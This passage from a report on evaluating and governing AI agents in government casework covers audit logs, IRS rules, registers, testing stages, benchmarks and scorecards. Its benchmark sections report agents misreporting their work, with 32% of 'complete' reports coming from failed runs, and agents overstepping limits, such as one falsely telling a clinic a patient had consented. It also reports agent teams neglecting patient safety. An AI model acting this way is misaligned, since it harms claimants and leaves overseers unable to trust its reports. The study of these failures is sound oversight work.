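| Every draft of the summary, and the employee's changes | Where the letter dropped out |
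| The model version and its instructions | Whether a rerun would test the same system |
| The employee's name, and the pages they opened | Who decided, and on what |

The software around the agent should generate the log, because a model's account of its work is unreliable. The most important entries are those showing which pages the agent skipped, because nothing else in the file records this.

A full record costs storage and creates another store of sensitive tax data, so the agency needs a fixed period after which it deletes it. That period has to outlast the time limits for appeals. The scorecard can then include a simple test:

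share of decisions that can be reconstructed = decisions a new official can explain from the record ÷ decisions sampled

An official should be able to state which documents a decision relied on, what the agent left out and who approved it. If officials can do this for only 70 of 100 old decisions, the agency could not properly answer a court's question in about three cases in ten.

### The American rules for high-impact AI

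*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, directs US federal agencies to adopt AI faster but to manage the risks of "high-impact" uses, and to stop using a system if they cannot adequately reduce its risks. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on someone.

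The IRS (2026) put the memorandum into its staff manual in February. For each high-impact use, staff must:

- test the system before launch
- complete an impact assessment, which includes an independent review (Canada's version also produces a score)
- monitor performance and harm
- train the people who use it
- provide human oversight and accountability
- offer consistent remedies or appeals
- consult users and the public

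An official has to approve each use of AI, and the inventory records the date and the name of that official, who answers for the system. The taxpayer also needs the name of an office that answers for the individual decision, which the inventory does not provide.

The rules leave several gaps. Software that only follows rules written by people doesn't count as AI, so the memorandum would not have covered MiDAS. Officials can argue that an agent that only prepares a file is not the principal basis for the decision. The manual presumes that fraud detection in government services is high-impact, but the responsible official can reject the presumption if they document why, subject to review. A pilot can skip some required practices if senior officials certify it, and the Treasury's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The public account of the fraud pilot does not include the IRS's classification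 of it.

Another rule, which may affect the pilot more, bars IRS staff from using AI output in their work without "direct human review" to confirm that it is true. Relying on the agent's summary without opening the taxpayer's pages would seem to break that rule, but an employee who reads every page would save less time than the IRS hopes.

Compliance has been slow. Agencies had 365 days to document it, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, which puts the deadline in April 2026. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Treasury's inspector general for tax found in September that four of the five IRS uses it examined had no testing documents. IRS managers said they had checked the data but had not prioritized documenting the checks. They promised impact assessments for all high-impact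 systems in use by November, seven months after the deadline. Five cases is a very small sample, and missing paperwork does not prove missing tests, but without the documents neither an outsider nor a court could tell whether the tests were done.

### Public registers

A register of algorithms lets people outside the agency know which systems exist. Of the 126 AI uses the IRS had in June 2025, it left 65 out of its public inventory because they were too sensitive or were exempt research, according to *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

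Britain has a more detailed format, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Departments fill in a record for each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The record covers who owns the tool, what it does, what data it uses, how staff are meant to review its output, and the main risks. The government made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024, but the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025. Departments can withhold information that would, for example, help people commit fraud, and this exemption is likely to affect the risk models that claimants most want to know about.

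Even a complete record describes a tool only as it was when the record was written. A claimant can learn from it that an official reviews each recommendation, but not how often officials change one. Adding the override rate and the catch rate, updated each year, would make these registers much more useful without revealing anything that helps fraudsters.

### Who can stop a faulty system?

Naming a responsible official in a register is of little use if that official looks at the system only once. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, interviewed six officials from six German agencies. In these agencies, a new project or a new kind of data mostly triggers a single approval, after which oversight largely stops. Some officials reduced the scope of their projects before showing them to the compliance team. The researchers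 argue that the departments using AI agents need to supervise them continuously, with some central control. Six interviews in one country can't show how common the problem is, though the IRS inventory also records approval as a date.

Staff who find a fault also need someone who will listen. In 2021 a fellow at the VA analysed 716,000 claims and reported that a tool meant to save three to five days was slowing decisions by five days on average. By his account, the VA repackaged the tool without changing the underlying model and put it back into use. It withdrew the tool that July and removed him the same week. A federal appeals court revived his whistleblower case in September 2026 (Santiago, 2026, *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*), ruling only that his allegations were detailed enough to be heard. An agency could report how many faults its staff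 raise, how many it answers within a month, and how many lead to a change. Under Robodebt, the agency gave no such answer to hundreds of lost appeals.

### Teams of agents

Responsibility can also get lost among the agents. Agencies may soon split a case between several, with one to collect documents, one to question the employer and one to draft the letter. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that ran on the same Claude model. In the main experiment, the agents had to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit, but it was impossible to do both, so they had to choose between safety and cost.

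With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, software built by a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than software built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, to notice that it harmed patients, and to fix it when they did notice. Many kept to their own part of the job. These differences in behaviour statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

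Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some models. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and letting it change anyone's work was more effective. On average, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 points over an ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification from the manager increased the gain to 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable.

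The evidence is weaker outside that experiment. In a news recommendation task, the gaps were between 3 and 17 points, and lost responsibility explained less of the gaps. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, did not test casework, and used a Claude model to judge the agents' behavior. But the result fits the Colorado benefits test, where accuracy on incomplete cases dropped without a separate supervising agent.

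An agency that uses a team of agents should therefore make one of them responsible for checking the complete file against the law, with the power to reopen any step. It can test this with planted files too. In the pay cut claim, testers could remove the email in which the worker objected, so that the agent that reads documents finds no objection to report and nothing prompts the agent that questions the employer to ask about one. If the team still drafts a refusal, no agent was in practice responsible for finding the missing fact. The lead agent cannot answer to a court or lose its job, so the record should also name the official who supervises it.

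## Testing an agent before and after launch

An agency can use planted files to check whether a team of agents misses an email, but it should find this out before any claimant depends on the answer. It can test an agent in five stages, each closer to real casework than the last.

| Stage | What it can measure | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: set tasks with known answers | Accuracy, premature decisions, running cost | How the agent handles this agency's files |
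| Trial on past cases | Quality and working time compared with staff | Waiting times, and how claimants respond |
| Running unseen beside staff | Error rates on current claims, for each group | Whether officials follow bad advice |
| Staggered launch | Waiting times, notices, officials' catch rate, first appeals | Slow changes after launch |
| Continuous audit | Any later decline, and the redress rate | What staff would have achieved without the agent |

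### What existing benchmarks cover

A benchmark lets a buyer compare several models on the same tasks. Most benchmarks for agents come from computer scientists who did not have a public office in mind. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, derived criteria from research on public administration and checked whether existing benchmarks meet them:

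- The tasks build on one another, as the steps of a claim do.
- The tasks and data are realistic.
- The tasks occur in public offices or fall under the same requirements.
- The results include what the agent costs to run.
- The results include how fairly it treats different groups.

A keyword search of preprints and conference archives found 1,312 papers. The researchers used a language model to write a short analysis of each one and mark each criterion yes, no or unknown. To check these labels, the researchers labelled 54 papers by hand, with two people on each. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 100% for perfect agreement and zero for agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually treat anything above 60% as moderate agreement.

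| Criterion | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Linked tasks | 63% | 29% |
| Realistic | 73% | 58% |
| Public sector | 73% | 79% |
| Cost | 64% | 100% |
| Fairness | 48% | 79% |

No benchmark met all the criteria. About 20.7% of the papers reported cost and 1.9% reported fairness, and only one paper reported both. Eight benchmarks covered a linked process specific to the public sector, in fields such as court administration and logistics. The fields the researchers list do not include benefits, tax or permits.

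The labels for linked tasks are clearly unreliable. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that this matters little, because the model applied labels more often than people did and still found no complete benchmark. That is true for linked tasks and realism, but the model labelled only 15% of the checked papers as public-sector, against 24% for people, so it may have missed some relevant benchmarks. The main finding probably holds anyway, because a complete benchmark must report both cost and fairness, and the model labelled those two criteria well.

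### Right results by the wrong route

Two benchmarks from 2026 come closer to casework. In *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an agent talks to a simulated person who needs help, searches a directory of 3,971 social services in Indiana and recommends one. Across 240 conversations, the best of seven models recommended the right service 67.5% of the time. But no model entered the person's requirements correctly in more than 38.75% of its searches, so agents often found a suitable service while ignoring something the person had said, such as which documents they had.

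Agents did much worse when the simulated person's first choice was unavailable and they had to ask what else would do. One model fell from 85% to 38%. Agents also did badly with people who contradicted themselves, for example by offering Thursday morning and then ruling it out. GPT-5.4 recommended the right service for 81% of cooperative people and 19% of those who contradicted themselves, although the latter would have given the true answer if asked to clarify. Afane and colleagues found a similar weakness in unemployment claims, where agents decided without asking for missing facts.

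*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests agents in 47 simulations based on real cases in which advocates helped patients get care, such as a new walker that an insurer has to pay for. The agent contacts clinics, insurers and suppliers. Software checks every action as it happens, including whether the patient has consented and whether the agent has evidence for its claims. A run passes only if it reaches the right outcome without breaking a rule.

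Claude Opus 5 reached the outcome in 81.6% of its runs, the highest rate of 14 models, but it did so by a permitted route in only 52.5%. Across all models, 921 runs reached the outcome, and in 254 of these the agent broke a rule, most often by acting without a permission it needed. In one case, a patient let the agent deal with a doctor's office, but the agent booked a visit at a wheelchair clinic and told the clinic that the patient had consented. An agency that scored only outcomes would count this run as a success.

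The models' ranking depends on what an agency counts. The last column below adds the cost of an official spending an hour, at an assumed $60, to correct each run that did not pass.

| Model | Reached the outcome | By a permitted route | Cost per case | Cost with repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.6% | 52.5% | $5.46 | $33.96 |
| Grok 4.6 | 66.0% | 52.5% | $2.25 | $30.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.4% | 48.9% | $1.44 | $32.10 |
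| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.0% | 36.9% | $0.20 | $38.06 |

The model that costs the least to run becomes the most expensive once the cost of repairing its work is included. This calculation assumes that officials know which cases failed, but the agents' own reports are unreliable. Of 717 final reports that clearly claimed the case was complete, 32% came from runs that had not reached the intended outcome.

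When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two of the models a safe sequence of steps, their pass rates rose from 30% to 91.5% and from 44% to 97%. This is encouraging for casework, where a staff manual often sets out the steps. Written guidance alone may not be enough, though, because agents still had a permission failure in 29% of the runs in which they had read the instructions on consent. The benchmark covers patient advocacy rather than agency decisions, and its 47 cases are too few to reliably distinguish the top six models. Nobody has measured how often human advocates break the same rules.

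An agency can build a test from its own records. *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026) tested ten models on folders of files like those of a city budget office or a hospital planning team. When the instructions left the task open, the models read the records in 97% of runs but produced work in only 19%. When told to write a summary of the files, they produced something in 86% of runs but read the records in only half of the runs. Most of the models are old or small, so the percentages matter less than the method, which needs only a set of files, a few fixed instructions and a rule-based check against the records.

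### The Colorado trial

A trial on past cases involves the agency's own staff. Magesh and colleagues ran one with Colorado's labour department to test a tool for the fact-finding stage of unemployment claims. The tool read the worker's and employer's accounts and suggested topics to follow up, such as an accusation of sleeping on a night shift. The adjudicator chose topics or typed an instruction, and the tool drafted questions that the adjudicator could edit.

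The researchers sampled 200 past claims in which the worker had quit. Eight adjudicators each handled ten claims a week, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, starting with a randomly chosen condition. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. The adjudicators produced 788 drafts, slightly fewer than planned because one of them was promoted midway.

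Six members of the department's quality team and senior management then made 1,598 comparisons between pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them. The pairs also included drafts by the model alone and the questions the department had originally sent.

| Comparison | Result | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with the tool, or without | No clear difference | 750 |
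| Adjudicator with the tool, or the model alone | Reviewers clearly preferred the adjudicator with the tool | 202 |
| Model alone, or the original questions | 54% preferred the model, 31% the original | 90 |
| Adjudicator without the tool, or the original questions | 56% preferred the adjudicator, 26% the original | 105 |

All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly, so a user survey alone would have favored buying it. Yet it saved an average of four seconds per draft, which is well within chance, and did not improve quality overall. It sped up some claims that were already quick, while on complex claims adjudicators used the time they gained for editing. The average number of questions per set rose from 3.8 to 4.3, which means slightly more work for claimants.

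The adjudicators sent only 22% of the agent's drafts unchanged, and their edits improved the drafts. But they knew they were in a trial, and they had no queue of waiting claims.

### Choosing what to compare with

The model's drafts and the drafts adjudicators wrote without it were both better than the original questions. Magesh and colleagues offer three possible reasons, each with a different consequence for the department.

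- The eight adjudicators may have been better than average, since their managers helped to choose them. The tool might then still help weaker staff.
- The conditions may have been better than in daily work, with no backlog and all the facts of a claim on one screen. The department could then get much of the gain from a better screen, with no language model.
- People may have taken more care because they knew someone would judge their work, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. That gain would probably fade after the trial.

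The time an agent appears to save can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose an office's records show 50 minutes of work per claim. In a trial, staff take 35 minutes without an agent and 34 with it. The agent saves 16 minutes compared with the records, but one minute compared with staff working without it in the trial. A vendor that tests its product only on old decisions will almost always report the larger figure. The fairer comparison is with staff who have the same time, files and screen.

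The 54% to 31% result is weaker evidence for the model alone than it looks, because with only 90 comparisons, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The result also doesn't show that the model could replace an adjudicator, since reviewers clearly preferred drafts that a person had edited.

The trial also gave weak evidence that the tool might make the quality of adjudicators' drafts more consistent. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers had rated these two adjudicators' unaided drafts below their colleagues', but with the tool the gap disappeared. That would matter for equal treatment because a claim's outcome should not depend on who handles it. But two people are too few to rely on, and the researchers grouped adjudicators by their survey answers, not by experience.

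The department would not let claimants' data leave its own systems, so the researchers used a model they could run there, LLaMA-3 8B, which was small and is now old. Much stronger downloadable models now exist, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came within four points of the best pass rate in BABA-Bench. A better model's questions might need less editing, but adjudicators save time only if they do edit less, and then they may also catch fewer mistakes. The trial stopped once the questions were written, so it could not measure whether better questions lead to better decisions, shorter waits or fewer appeals.

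### Los Angeles: where suggestions help

A trial in Los Angeles found a much larger effect. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 caseworkers from nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions on California's food aid rules. A randomly chosen 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance and varied the share that were right from 53% to 100%.

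Caseworkers who worked alone answered 49% of questions correctly, and those who saw a chatbot's suggestions averaged 70%. The two groups took about the same time, 37 and 38 seconds per question. The gain depended on the chatbot's accuracy, but even caseworkers whose suggestions were at least 96% correct scored only 76%, so they would have done better by copying every suggestion. Caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy.

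For 35 of the questions, the researchers could compare how caseworkers did with correct suggestions, incorrect suggestions and no suggestions. The last column of the table below, calculated from their results, shows how accurate a chatbot must be for caseworkers to do better with it than without it.

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
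| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

Even an inaccurate chatbot helps people on hard questions, which they would mostly have got wrong without it. On easy questions, it has to be right about four times in five to avoid making their answers worse. That figure is rough because it comes from only four easy questions, but it suggests that an agency could offer staff suggestions on difficult points and not on routine ones.

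This may also explain the difference from Colorado, where the adjudicators did a familiar part of their own job. The Los Angeles caseworkers cover a dozen or more programmes and said only about half the questions resembled their daily work. The Los Angeles result is also close to a best case, because the researchers picked the most helpful correct suggestions and nobody had to type a question. The real chatbot behind the study, built by the company Nava, scored 85% on the multiple-choice questions and 76% on open-ended versions of a sample of them.

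### Running unseen beside staff

In the next stage, the agent works on live claims while officials decide them as usual without seeing its results. This can reveal problems that don't appear in old files, such as a new kind of employer form. It also shows how well the agent handles ordinary claims, which may differ from the ones an agency picks for a test. Amsterdam's fraud model, for example, was trained on past investigations of people already under suspicion.

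Officials make mistakes too, so the agency cannot judge the agent only by whether it matches their decisions. Suppose the agent and the officials differ on 240 of 2,000 claims. Reviewers who don't know who made each decision side with the officials on 90, with the agent on 130, and find both answers defensible on 20. They also check 300 of the 1,760 claims on which the agent and the officials agreed and find 3% wrong, which implies about 53 mistakes that both made.

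| | Officials | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong where they differed | 130 | 90 |
| Wrong where they agreed | 53 | 53 |
| Error rate | 9.2% | 7.2% |

An agency that skipped the check of agreed claims would underestimate both error rates.

An agent that gathers evidence is harder to test this way, because real claimants would notice its questions. So it sees only the answers to the officials' questions, and it may look better than it is because the officials have already done the fact-finding. Reviewers need to compare the questions the agent would have sent with those the officials sent. For the worker with the pay cut, they would check whether the agent planned to ask if colleagues took the same cut.

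### A staggered launch

A staggered launch gives the agent to a few people or offices first. Britain's government is taking this approach with GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions about public services but does not decide cases. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), a first pilot on the web had 10,136 users and a second, in an app, had 641. The agency then decided to open the assistant to everyone who uses the app and to start tests on the wider website later.

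The first pilot showed that people sometimes phrased questions in ways the assistant couldn't answer, so the team let it ask what they meant. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, partly because the underlying models improved. The evidence on user satisfaction is weaker. The team reports that 73% of app users found the assistant useful, but it lists only 45 survey responses for that pilot, which would give a margin of error of about 13 points.

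If an agency has many offices, it can choose at random which ones start using the agent first and use the rest as a comparison. Suppose five of twenty offices start, and their error rate falls from 12% to 9% over a quarter. In the offices still waiting, it falls from 12% to 11%, perhaps because of a training course. The agent then accounts for about two of the three points. Because offices differ in other ways, five is a small sample, and the agency should repeat the comparison as each new group starts.

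Each step also has to last long enough for appeals to be settled. In Australia, internal review and a tribunal appeal over benefits together take about 23 weeks. If an agency adds a group of offices every six weeks, all twenty offices will be using the agent before the first group's appeals are settled.

#### When staff stop using the tool

A launch can also fail because staff stop using the tool. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a 14-week pilot of the Los Angeles chatbot with 61 caseworkers in six organisations. About 65% of those with access used it, sending an average of 14 questions each, or about one a week. Use fell over time and was highest where organisations kept encouraging it.

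Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives practical reasons why caseworkers didn't use the tool more. Some checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot that it existed. Others wanted local information that it lacked, such as nearby shelters, or feared that the rules it gave were out of date.

Chen and colleagues report that the chatbot improves accuracy by an average of 40%. That is roughly the 21-point gain in the randomised trial, measured against a starting level of 49%, and the trial used prepared suggestions. The gain in daily work depends on use:

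average gain = gain when staff use the tool × share of questions on which they use it

If a caseworker faces 20 questions a week and asks the chatbot about one, a 21-point gain in accuracy on that question raises overall accuracy by about one point. The scorecard should therefore report how often caseworkers use the chatbot each week, because an average over the whole pilot hides any decline in use.

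### When the model, the law or the caseload changes

Agencies have little settled guidance for monitoring an agent after launch. In its literature review and three workshops, the US standards agency, NIST (2026), found repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring. Agencies can still prepare for three changes that will almost certainly come.

The vendor may replace the model. During their study, Kozachek and Srivastava's provider stopped offering Claude Sonnet 4, so they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the last set of runs. In 35% of those runs, Sonnet 4.5 wrote a file that contradicted the records. The older model had done so in at most 14% of earlier runs, judging from the totals for all ten models. The instruction had also changed, but the other nine models behaved almost the same under both instructions. The newer model also did far more useful work, so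 an agency that measured only output would have seen the switch as an improvement.

An agency needs a fixed set of closed claims with known answers to run before every switch to a new model. Suppose the old model gets 460 of 500 right and the new one gets 465. The new model may have corrected 25 mistakes and made 20 new ones. If most of the new mistakes are wrongful denials, the agency should not switch, even though the total improved. The contract should require notice of any model change and keep the old version available until the test is done.

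A change in the law can make a test wrong. A US law of 2025 ended food aid for many refugees and people granted asylum, and Gosciak and colleagues warn that their questions may need updating. An agent that ignored the new law would score better on the old questions than one that applied it. Each test question should carry the date of the rule behind it, and the agency should rewrite the affected questions before the law takes effect. It should also rerun the unaffected questions, because new instructions can change the agent's answers to those as well. Showing a date on each answer would also help staff, and the Los Angeles caseworkers asked for this.

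An agent's average error rate can rise because the caseload changes, even if the agent stays the same. If an agent gets 4% of simple claims and 16% of disputed claims wrong, and 80% of claims are simple, its error rate is 6.4%. If a recession or a surge of AI-written submissions, like those that Schmitz and colleagues documented, lowers the share of simple claims to half, the rate rises to 10%. An agency that watches only the average will look for a fault in the model when it needs more staff on disputed claims.

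Once every office uses the agent, the agency loses its comparison group. It can keep one by sending a random 2% of claims to officials who work without the agent. An office with 1,000 claims a week would have about 1,000 such decisions after a year, enough to estimate the officials' error rate to within about two percentage points. This also keeps some staff in practice at deciding claims themselves.

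### Deciding in advance when to stop

In its guidance on trials, the *Test, Learn and Grow Playbook* (2026), the British Cabinet Office asks teams to agree before a test what evidence would lead them to continue, change the idea, pause or stop. This helps them avoid giving early good news too much weight or carrying on because of the effort already spent. Both mistakes are likely when an agency has paid for an agent and announced it. Amsterdam's project team wanted another year of tests when the responsible official ended its pilot. Criteria agreed beforehand can settle this kind of dispute.

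For a benefits agent, the criteria might look like this:

| Decision | Example of a rule set before launch |
|---|---|
| Continue | Wrongful denials are no more common than among officials who work without the agent |
| Change | The agent does well overall but fails on one type of claim |
| Pause | Auditors find 8 or more wrong decisions in a weekly sample of 50 |
| Stop | Two rounds of changes have not brought wrongful denials down to the officials' rate |

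If the agent normally gets 6% of claims wrong, a weekly sample of 50 contains three mistakes on average, and chance alone would produce the eight or more that trigger a pause in about one week in a hundred. If the error rate doubles to 12%, the rule triggers in only about one week in four, so the agency would take four weeks on average to notice. An office with 1,000 claims a week would make about 240 extra mistakes in that time. A lower threshold would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms. A larger sample would improve both but require more auditing.

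After a single serious failure, such as the agent inventing a document or sending one person's file to another, the agency should pause the function involved on the same day rather than wait for a weekly count.

An agency can pause an agent only if people can take over its work. If an agent has halved the work per claim and the office has halved its staff to match, the office can settle only 500 of the 1,000 claims it receives each week while the agent is paused, and the backlog grows by 2,000 in four weeks. Managers in that position will be tempted to leave a faulty agent running. For its stopping rule to work, the agency has to keep enough trained staff, or arrange to borrow them, and include their cost when it calculates what the agent saves.

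## Combining the measures into one scorecard

Even with all these measures, an agency still has to decide whether to keep, change or stop its AI agent, and the measures will rarely all support the same choice. An agent can cut waiting times and wrongly refuse more people in the same quarter. The agency's method of combining the figures can then determine the decision before anyone has debated it.

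For example, suppose a benefits office has 10,000 claims to decide, of which 7,000 are valid. It could leave the decisions to staff, leave them to an agent, or use a mixed design in which the agent grants the clear cases and staff decide the rest.

| | Staff alone | Agent alone | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 30 days | 2 days | 10 days |
| Cost per claim | €60 | €8 | €32 |
| Wrongful denials | 350 | 560 | 210 |
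| Wrongful grants | 120 | 150 | 150 |
| Claims decided correctly | 95.3% | 92.9% | 96.4% |

### A weighted index

The most familiar method is to turn each measure into a score between 0 and 1, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results. The office might use these scores:

speed = 1 − days ÷ 30

cost = 1 − euros ÷ 60

accuracy = share of claims decided correctly

| | Staff alone | Agent alone | Mixed design |
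|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Index with equal weights | 0.32 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

The agent alone scores highest by a wide margin, although it wrongly refuses more people than either alternative. Accuracy hardly affects the total because its scores run only from 0.93 to 0.96, while speed and cost scores run from 0 to about 0.9. Even a poor office decides most claims correctly. Shortening the wait by one day counts as much as avoiding 333 wrong decisions, and one wrong decision counts as much as €60 of spending. Nobody at the office chose these exchange rates, which result from dividing by 30 and by 60.

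Even if accuracy gets 80% of the weight and speed and cost get 10% each, the agent alone scores higher than the mixed design, 0.92 to 0.88. The mixed design scores higher only when accuracy has more than about 90% of the weight.

The office could instead rescale accuracy so that the least accurate option scores 0 and the most accurate scores 1. With equal weights, the mixed design then scores higher than the agent alone, 0.71 to 0.60. But if a vendor offers a fourth option that nobody would buy because it decides only 80% of claims correctly, that option becomes the new zero. The agent's accuracy score rises from 0 to 0.79, which reverses the ranking and puts the agent alone ahead of the mixed design again, 0.86 to 0.71.

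### A table without a total

The office could publish only the first table. Readers would see the 560 wrongful denials next to the €8, with neither figure hidden in a combined score. This is the most honest format for the public, and an agency should publish it whatever else it does.

A table that lists each measure separately doesn't produce a decision. A finance director can point to the cost row this year and a minister to the denials row next year, and neither has to explain the change in priority. The table also grows quickly. Twelve measures for three designs and four groups of claimants make 144 figures, and an official with a tight deadline will probably look only at the two or three that are familiar.

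### Gates, then cost

A gate is a minimum on one measure that no gain on another can offset. The office rejects every design that fails a gate and picks the cheapest of the rest. A sensible gate for benefits is the share of valid claimants who remain wrongly denied after appeals:

share still wrongly denied = wrongful denials × (1 − share who appeal × share of appeals that succeed) ÷ valid claims

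If a fifth of wrongly denied claimants appeal and 90% of them succeed, appeals correct 18% of wrongful denials. After appeals, 4.1% of valid claimants remain wrongly denied with staff alone, 6.6% with the agent alone and 2.5% with the mixed design. Only the mixed design passes a gate that caps this rate at 3%.

| Gate | Designs that pass | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | None |
| 3% | Mixed | Mixed |
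| 5% | Staff alone, mixed | Mixed |
| 7% | All three | Agent alone |

Any gate from 2.5% to 6.5% gives the same answer, so officials who disagree about the exact number may still agree on the decision. With a 2% gate, the current staff fail too, and because the office can't stop deciding claims, it needs a fallback rule, such as using the design that comes closest to passing and setting a date by which it must pass. The agent alone could also pass the 3% gate, but only if about 70% of the people it wrongly refused appealed.

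Gates have faults too, and the worst appear near the threshold. If one design costs €8 a claim and wrongly denies 3.1% of valid claimants, and another costs €60 and wrongly denies 2.9%, a 3% gate requires the office to choose the second. It would spend €520,000 more to prevent 14 wrongful denials, or about €37,000 each. An office should be able to ask for an exception in such a case, but whoever grants it should not keep the savings, and the reasons should be public.

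Every added gate can also exclude a good design. Staff alone wrongly grant 4% of the 3,000 invalid claims, and the other two designs wrongly grant 5%. If the office sets the gate on denials at 5% and adds a gate of 4.5% on wrongful grants, only the staff-only design passes. It is the slowest and most expensive design, and it leaves 115 more valid claimants without their money than the mixed design does.

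The office also does not know these rates exactly. Under the mixed design it refuses 3,060 claims. If auditors check 1,000 refusals, their estimate of the share still wrongly denied could easily fall anywhere from 1.9% to 3.0%. The office has to decide beforehand whether the estimate must clear the gate or the whole range must. Requiring the whole range to clear it gives the office a reason to audit more claims. A poor design can pass by luck if only the estimate has to clear it.

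Timing is another reason to prefer gates to an index. Savings show up in the first quarter, but appeals take months. Wuttke and colleagues add that agencies find it harder to take work back from AI as they replace their own experts. An office that lets early savings offset later harm may discover the harm when it can no longer reverse the decision to use AI.

### Plotting the options

The office can also plot each design by its cost and the share still wrongly denied, and cross out any design that another beats on both. Economists call the remaining designs the Pareto frontier. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest this kind of plot for comparing the cost and performance of AI agents.

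The mixed design is cheaper than staff alone and leaves fewer people wrongly denied, so the choice is between the mixed design and the agent alone. The mixed design costs €24 more per claim than the agent alone, or €240,000 in all, and leaves 287 fewer people wrongly denied, which works out to about €840 per person. Whether to pay that is a political question, but people can discuss €840 per person much more easily than a weight of one third.

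The plot works best with two or three measures. If the office adds wrongful grants as a measure, the staff-only design returns to the frontier because it makes 30 fewer of them. With a dozen measures, almost every design is best at something, so the plot rules out few designs.

The mixed design is a range of designs, because the office decides how clear a case must be before the agent may grant it. The office can run several settings on old claims and plot the results. It can then sensibly use the plot to find the settings worth considering, apply the gates to those, and choose the cheapest that passes.

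### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada has used a weighted index since 2019 to rate systems' risk before launch, though not to judge their results. Federal departments must fill in an online questionnaire for any system that makes or supports a decision about a client. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for precautions may deduct 15% from its risk score.

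The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system at one of four levels. The table shows the requirements that vary by level under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

| Level | Score | Final decision | Who approves the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | The system may make it | No special approval |
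| II, moderate | 26–50% | The system may make it | No special approval |
| III, high | 51–75% | A person must make it | The head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | A person must make it | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the directive may well cover AI agents, because it applies to any system that assists or replaces an official's judgement.

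Linking the score to safeguards is a strength, since a high score has consequences. But the score has the usual faults of an index. The 20 questions on how the system affects people are worth at most 52 points, fewer than the 16 questions on data, which are worth 55. A system with the worst possible answers on all 20 and no points from other questions would score 31%, which is "moderate". This is an extreme case, because real systems also get points from other questions.

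Because of the deduction, a single point for precautions can determine whether a person must make the final decision. A system with 95 risk points scores 56%, which puts it at Level III. It stays there if the department has 61 points for precautions. With 62, the department passes the 80% mark and the system's score falls to 48%. That moves the system to Level II, where no person has to make the final decision.

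Under the instructions, departments should also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is prudent for the questions on precautions, but on the questions about risk it gives a department that has never looked into a danger a better rating than one that has looked and found it.

#### How departments fill it in

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studies the completed assessment for a system that sorts visitor visa applications. The system puts applications into tiers by complexity and can find an applicant eligible, but only officers can refuse an application, which is close to the mixed design in the worked example. The department rated the system Level II and put its effect on people's rights at "little to no impact", mainly because it only sorts applications and automates only favourable findings.

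Only nine of the 65 risk questions require a written explanation, so readers learn little about the reasoning. The assessment mentions bias tests, audit trails and logs of overruled results, but most of that material is not public. It also gives little detail on how sorting affects what happens to an application, although an applicant in a slow tier could wait much longer.

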